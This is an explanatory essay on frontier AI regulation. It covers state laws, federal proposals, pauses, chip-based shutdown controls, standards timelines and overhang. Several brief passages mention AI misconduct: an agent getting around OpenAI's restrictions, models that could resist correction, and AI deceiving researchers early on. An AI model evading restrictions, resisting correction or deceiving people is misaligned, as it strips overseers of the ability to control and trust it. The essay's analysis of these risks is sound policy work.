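California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also summarize for the office the risks from models they use only internally. This requirement partly covers the unreleased models that the EU's rules seem to miss.

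Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which a company at the revenue threshold earns in about 18 hours. Breaking its own published plan counts as a violation, so the law gives some legal force to promises that were previously voluntary. But the company still decides what to promise, and it can change the plan if it publishes its reasons, so SB 53 wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

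New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar transparency bill, and Anthropic supported all three, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. This might encourage companies to seek certification without the threat of a fine, but they would also look for the most lenient certifier. Amodei's latest plan would instead keep a company liable for harm caused by its negligence, even if it had followed every AI rule.

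The other bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. The register would give the public somewhere to complain about an auditor who isn't independent, but it couldn't show that an auditor is competent.

### A regulator that can say no

Anthropic and OpenAI both want federal rules for the most capable models, but they disagree about whether a regulator should be able to stop a model. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving a government agency this power, much as the Federal Aviation Administration must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers. The rules would cover developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

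OpenAI's plan from the same month gives the testing role to CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would be required to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments". It would also treat recursive self-improvement as an urgent priority and develop standards for assessing it. In September, OpenAI added that it would work on industry standards with or without government support and wanted compatible international rules for deciding when to slow or stop development.

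OpenAI's approach has the advantage that an agency could start testing before anyone had agreed on what counts as too dangerous. In the example with two developers, it would raise the chance of detection but add no fine. That might be enough if a bad result led other companies, customers or Congress to react. The plan doesn't make clear what should happen if a developer releases a model after tests show it is too dangerous.

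The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants federal law to replace those covering the same frontier risks, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a federal law that had weaker penalties, developers would face less enforcement than they do now.

Amodei's November essay extends the proposed powers. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they first use it internally, as well as when they release it. After building a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes his comparison of the waiting period to a reactor's control rod. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, during which it can still use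 the model for safety and security research.

That exception would be hard to police. An engineer who asks the model to repair a training program might be making the next model safer, more capable or both. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project accepts that its own preferred rule would require auditors to recognise when people are using AI to automate AI research. That rule would cap the risk of an existential catastrophe, for example at less than 1 percent per month. A company just under that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11 percent, which seems far too high, and nobody can measure such a risk to within 1 percent anyway.

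Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may make federal legislation more likely. But Trump can veto a bill, and his administration has said it would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### The United States and China

An American speed limit would not bind Chinese developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei welcomes an incident hotline that the two governments agreed to set up when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. They also agreed to hold talks on AI, and Axios reported at the time that the next exchange was due by November. A hotline would be valuable if agents from one country attacked computers in the other, since each side could say the attack was an accident, but it gives neither side a right to inspect anything.

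The US and Chinese governments both reacted coldly to the call for a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", while China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". China's suspicion is understandable, because Amodei also wants to keep the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips.

The strongest practical argument against one country slowing down alone is that it could lose ground to others. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed American progress by 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual delay would be shorter, since companies can do other research while they wait. China also learns from American models, so it might slow down a little too.

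### Banning superintelligence

Some people want to ban superintelligence rather than regulate its development. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others signed in October 2025, calls for a ban until the public strongly supports superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. It sets a goal, but nobody could enforce it yet because it specifies neither an inspector nor a limit.

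In *Chapter 8* of his online book *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) explains how a ban might work. He thinks governments would have to stop companies, and international agreements would have to stop governments. Inspectors would mainly check chips, because chips for advanced AI are scarce, expensive and very hard to make, while software is easy to copy and carry across a border.

Chips can also help enforce the rules. Aguirre describes hardware that reports its location, connects only to approved chips, or stops after a set number of calculations until it receives new permission. A regulator could remotely shut down a forbidden project by refusing the next permission. This works only for chips built with these features, and companies already own huge numbers of chips without them.

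Aguirre suggests a limit of 10²⁷ calculations for training a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed a treaty in November 2025 with a limit of 10²⁴, roughly a twentieth of outside estimates of what GPT-4 needed. The treaty would also require countries to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit, so smaller, unmonitored groups of chips wouldn't matter much.

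Better algorithms would slowly undermine both limits, as they do the EU's threshold. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could make up the thousandfold difference between the two limits in a little over six years. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer. Such a ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because work on a new algorithm can start on a whiteboard. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers.

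### Cartels and kill switches

Limits on AI could protect the companies that propose them. The American Conservative argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply with Amodei's rules. Laws like SB 53 address this by exempting small companies from most duties, but according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that a revenue threshold spares them. For instance, a large customer might ask a small supplier for the same documents that the law requires from large companies.

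The objection applies more strongly to costly approval procedures than to a waiting period. Anthropic's trial covers only models that advance the frontier, so a similar law would slow the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up. Karpf's complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is harder to answer. He accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry, and especially the head of the leading company, should decide the pace.

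An agreement between companies might also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact to slow down could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A company that slows down alone, as Anthropic did, faces less of this legal risk.

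*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways in which developers could stop after a model fails a safety test. They could stop voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to stop, use the same auditor and all stop if any model fails, or be required to stop by law. A private agreement among rivals is probably the most likely to break competition law. A legal requirement avoids that problem and also binds companies that would never have signed an agreement.

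But the law would give somebody great power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei spends pages on making AI safe and none on controlling the officials who could switch it off. His complaint applies even more to Aguirre's chips, since whoever issues the permissions could also cut off a political opponent or a rival country. Courts, published decisions and having several independent bodies issue permissions would reduce this danger, though each would slow efforts to stop a model in an emergency. Leaving the race unregulated has a similar danger, because the winner might gain power that no government could check. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that competition helps to prevent this, but it does so only while no company gets far ahead of the others.

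Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic controls in general. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence will make things much worse, and that governments should make society more resilient instead. Resilience would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. But it wouldn't replace inspections if a developer were close to superintelligence, because society would then have to withstand something it had never seen.

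A last objection is that governments are too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. One answer is to pass a general law early and let an agency adjust the details, as his extendable waiting period would. An agency can issue an order within days, but only if it has enough staff who understand the technology, which is already a concern with the EU's team of 36.

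## Does the speed of the transition change which standards are needed?

Yes. Certificates, lawsuits and accident investigations work best in a slow transition, because they depend on people having time to learn from experience. A fast transition needs limits and automatic stops that are ready before anything goes wrong. Secure computers, common measurements and incident reports help at any speed.

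### How long a standard takes to write

ISO offers its committees timetables of 18, 24 and 36 months, which start once members have approved the project. ISO allows three months for that vote. According to an e-book from Enterprise Engagement, the whole process takes three years on average.

On the 36-month timetable, drafting takes about two years, and translation, voting, comments and publication take another year. The 24-month timetable halves the drafting time but leaves the final year almost unchanged. So even a committee that agreed on a text immediately would need about a year to publish it.

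The table shows how much an AI ability would grow in the meantime at two doubling rates. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onwards, and more recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

| Time to write the standard | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | 23-fold | 7-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 13-fold |
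| 36 months | 512-fold | 48-fold |

If AI could do one-hour tasks when a three-year project began, it could do 512-hour tasks by the end at the faster rate, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. At the slower rate, it could do 48-hour tasks, a little over a week's work. These figures are only illustrative, because either trend could change and real work is messier than the tests.

At both rates, a standard that named a specific level of ability when drafting began would be badly out of date on the day ISO published it. It might then stay unchanged for years, since national bodies review standards every five years (IMSM, *How ISOs are developed*, 2018). A standard for a method, such as how to time an emergency shutdown, goes out of date more slowly. ISO could therefore standardise the methods and leave the numbers to an agency that can change them within weeks.

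### Learning from small failures

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it would give people time to try the systems, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI hoped to avoid having only "one shot to get it right" by releasing weaker systems first.

People could learn from the attack on Hugging Face because the models were still too weak to do irreparable damage. But OpenAI learned slowly, and another agent got around its restrictions two months later.

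Some failures leave no chance to apply the lesson. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) begins with the space probe Viking 1, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery started to wear out. Engineers could still send it new software, but in 1982 a faulty update overwrote the data the probe used to point its antenna at Earth. They could work out what had gone wrong but could no longer send a correction.

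A system that can resist correction could cut off its makers in a similar way. A reader commenting on *Irretrievability* calls a try "critical" if it is likely to prevent further tries. If a first mission to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth fails early enough, people can send another, but extra time doesn't provide a second try after people have lost control of a superintelligence.

Much of the dispute is about how much people can learn beforehand. Christiano argued earlier that researchers can learn a lot about controlling AI from experiments and trial and error. The AI researcher Sam Marks added that AI may try to deceive people before it is good at deception, which would give researchers some chances to catch it and improve their methods. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he doesn't deny this, and that what matters is whether people can learn enough. One of them compares it to asking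 whether a painter will sell enough pictures to cover the rent, which can't be answered just by saying that selling pictures brings in money.

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* also separates the two claims, since someone can believe the first critical try has to succeed and still expect to learn a lot from earlier failures.

Speed affects how closely the first model that could resist human control resembles the ones researchers have already studied. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last and researchers have a year to examine it, that first model will be fairly familiar. If AI produces ten generations of models in a year, most of what researchers know will come from much weaker systems. A slow transition therefore improves the odds that the safeguards against losing control will hold, but they still have to work the first time.

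### Which standards suit which speed

| Kind of standard | Transition it suits | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certification for a stated use | Slow | Assessors need a stable system and time to test it |
| Liability | Slow | Courts award damages after the harm, often years later |
| Learning from incidents | Slow | Investigators have to finish before a much more capable system arrives |
| Limits agreed in advance | Fast | There may be no time to negotiate during an emergency |
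| Automatic stops | Fast | People may notice a problem too late |
| Rules on internal use before release | Fast | Much of the progress may happen before a company sells anything |
| Security | Both | A thief can run a stolen model without its safeguards |
| Common measurement | Both | People need to know whether progress is speeding up |
| Reporting | Both | Outsiders can't respond to things they don't know about |

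Suppose investigators need six months to explain an accident and change the rules. If developers train one new generation of models a year, the new rules can be in place before the next one. If they train one every month, six more generations will appear before the rules change, and all of them may have the same fault.

Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds what a company can pay, or when nobody would be left to sue, as with human extinction. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company from causing $1 billion of damage much better than from causing $100 trillion, because no company has $100 trillion.

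Rules on internal use matter more as the gap grows between the models a company has built and those it has released. If a company built a new generation every month and tested each for four months before release, its own researchers would be using a model four generations ahead of the public's. A rule that applied only at release would not cover the four newest generations.

Assessors can adapt certification to a faster transition by using the continuous audits The Millennium Project envisions for AGI, as long as they can finish each test before the system changes.

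The transition could also change speed partway through. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI expected the final stages to be quick even if the transition began slowly. So although it favoured gradual change, it wanted public standards for when to stop a training run, and thought the most advanced developers might have to limit how fast they increased computing power. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* later called for an organisation that would let the world slow frontier development together when needed. If the speed can change, it would be a mistake to wait for fast progress before writing the rules for it.

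### Would a pause store up a jump?

A limit on training slows AI while it lasts, but some writers think it would make later progress more sudden. Chipmakers would keep improving their products during a pause, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. Researchers call this unused potential an "overhang". *AI pause will likely backfire* lists a higher chance of a fast takeoff among three ways a pause could do harm. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* adds that a longer pause would lead to a bigger jump, so a society that expected it might never dare to end the pause.

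The possible size of the jump depends on which kinds of progress continue during the pause. A reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* imagines three new generations of graphics cards in three years, each four times as good as the last, so that the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power. The trend that Genewein and colleagues use, 1.5-fold a year, would give only a 3.4-fold increase over three years. But if algorithms also kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the increase in effective computing power would be about 91-fold. A limit on large training runs alone could therefore lead to a far larger jump than one that also slowed research on algorithms.

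A short wait would have a much smaller effect. At the same trend, computation would become only about 10 percent cheaper over 90 days, the longest initial wait Amodei proposes.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a large jump would happen only if the limit ended suddenly or developers evaded it, and progress then caught up with where it would have been without the pause. The limit could end suddenly if a court struck it down or a government panicked about a foreign rival. Full catch-up is less likely, because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ calculations would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ the year before. A pause would also reduce the income, investment and help from AI that would otherwise speed up developers' research.

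There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up after an outside event stops their progress. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks at several hundred graphs and finds no good example. The closest is the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963, while engineers were developing jet engines for aircraft. Once cars used these engines, the record rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

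In the comments under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a reader suggests the Washington naval treaty, which limited battleships between the world wars, as another case. By his count, the strength of the American aircraft carrier fleet then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. The study's author found the data on fleet sizes too unreliable to use. The United States would also have built many ships for a war with Japan without the treaty.

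AI could still be an exception, because its progress depends heavily on computing power. But AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a pause would probably slow chip development too, whereas builders of record-breaking cars had no such influence on the development of jet engines.

Even if AI jumped ahead after a pause, it might still be less advanced than it would have been without one. Suppose AI normally advances one step a year, but developers pause for three years and then advance two steps a year. After five years they have taken four steps instead of five, but people have had only six months to adapt to each step instead of a year. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that people often don't make clear whether they think an overhang would make a pause harmful or only less helpful.

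The lost time would matter most near the end, when safety researchers could study models close to the dangerous ones. AI Impacts also expects smoother progress to help standard-setters and auditors. It recommends deciding in advance how a limit will end, for example by raising it gradually or replacing it with audits of training runs. There is a precedent in biology, where in 1974 scientists stopped experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and replaced the ban with strict guidelines after a conference the following year.

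### The cost of being wrong about speed

Suppose governments expect decades of gradual change, but AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a year. Standards committees would still be writing drafts, and courts would not have decided their first big cases. Companies would have to improvise limits while competing with one another. People could repair much of the damage later, but only if the companies had kept control of the AI.

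Preparing for a fast transition that never comes also does harm, especially if the preparation includes a long pause. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them. If it could prevent even 1 percent of those deaths, a needless delay of 90 days would result in about 150,000 preventable deaths.

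In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because they would no longer age. Launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. The model gives no weight to future generations. The same reasoning would justify killing 97 percent of people if the rest could then live for 1,400 years, which few would accept. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

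Bostrom's more detailed models support more caution. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, because safety research moves fastest once researchers have the real system to study. However, the models treat the launch as a single event, which Bostrom admits is a simplification. If a company is already using the system to build its successor, part of the launch has happened before the pause begins.

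False alarms can also make people less willing to listen to the next warning. In 2019, OpenAI initially released only a small version of its language model GPT-2 because it worried about misuse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI now considers this "outsized caution" that came from expecting AGI to arrive as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees, arguing that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already a gradual approach and that many safety experts valued it given what people knew then.

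A needless pause might do less economic harm than one would expect. Reed's interview summary points out that people are far from making full use of existing models, and could spend years learning to use them better even if developers trained no new ones.

Whether preparing for a fast transition is worthwhile depends on how likely one is and how much worse it would be to be caught unprepared than to prepare for nothing. If it would be 20 times as bad, preparation is worthwhile when the chance of a fast transition is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. If it would be only twice as bad, the chance has to be above one third. These ratios are invented, but many preparations are much less of a burden than a pause. An automatic stop that nobody ever needs takes some engineering work and occasional drills. A limit on capability is little burden until a model gets near it, which will take a long time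 if progress is slow.

Developers can also use test results to decide when to launch, so that they don't have to predict the speed of the transition. In one of Bostrom's models, developers launch a system soon if it keeps passing safety tests and continue working on it if it fails. The chance of failing each test equals the chance that the system would cause a catastrophe. If that risk stayed constant, a system with an 80 percent risk would pass five tests in a row only about 3 times in 10,000, but a system with a 20 percent risk would do so about a third of the time. Such tests would stop the most dangerous systems but let through many that were far too risky. A failed test would help only if the people in charge were willing to delay the launch.
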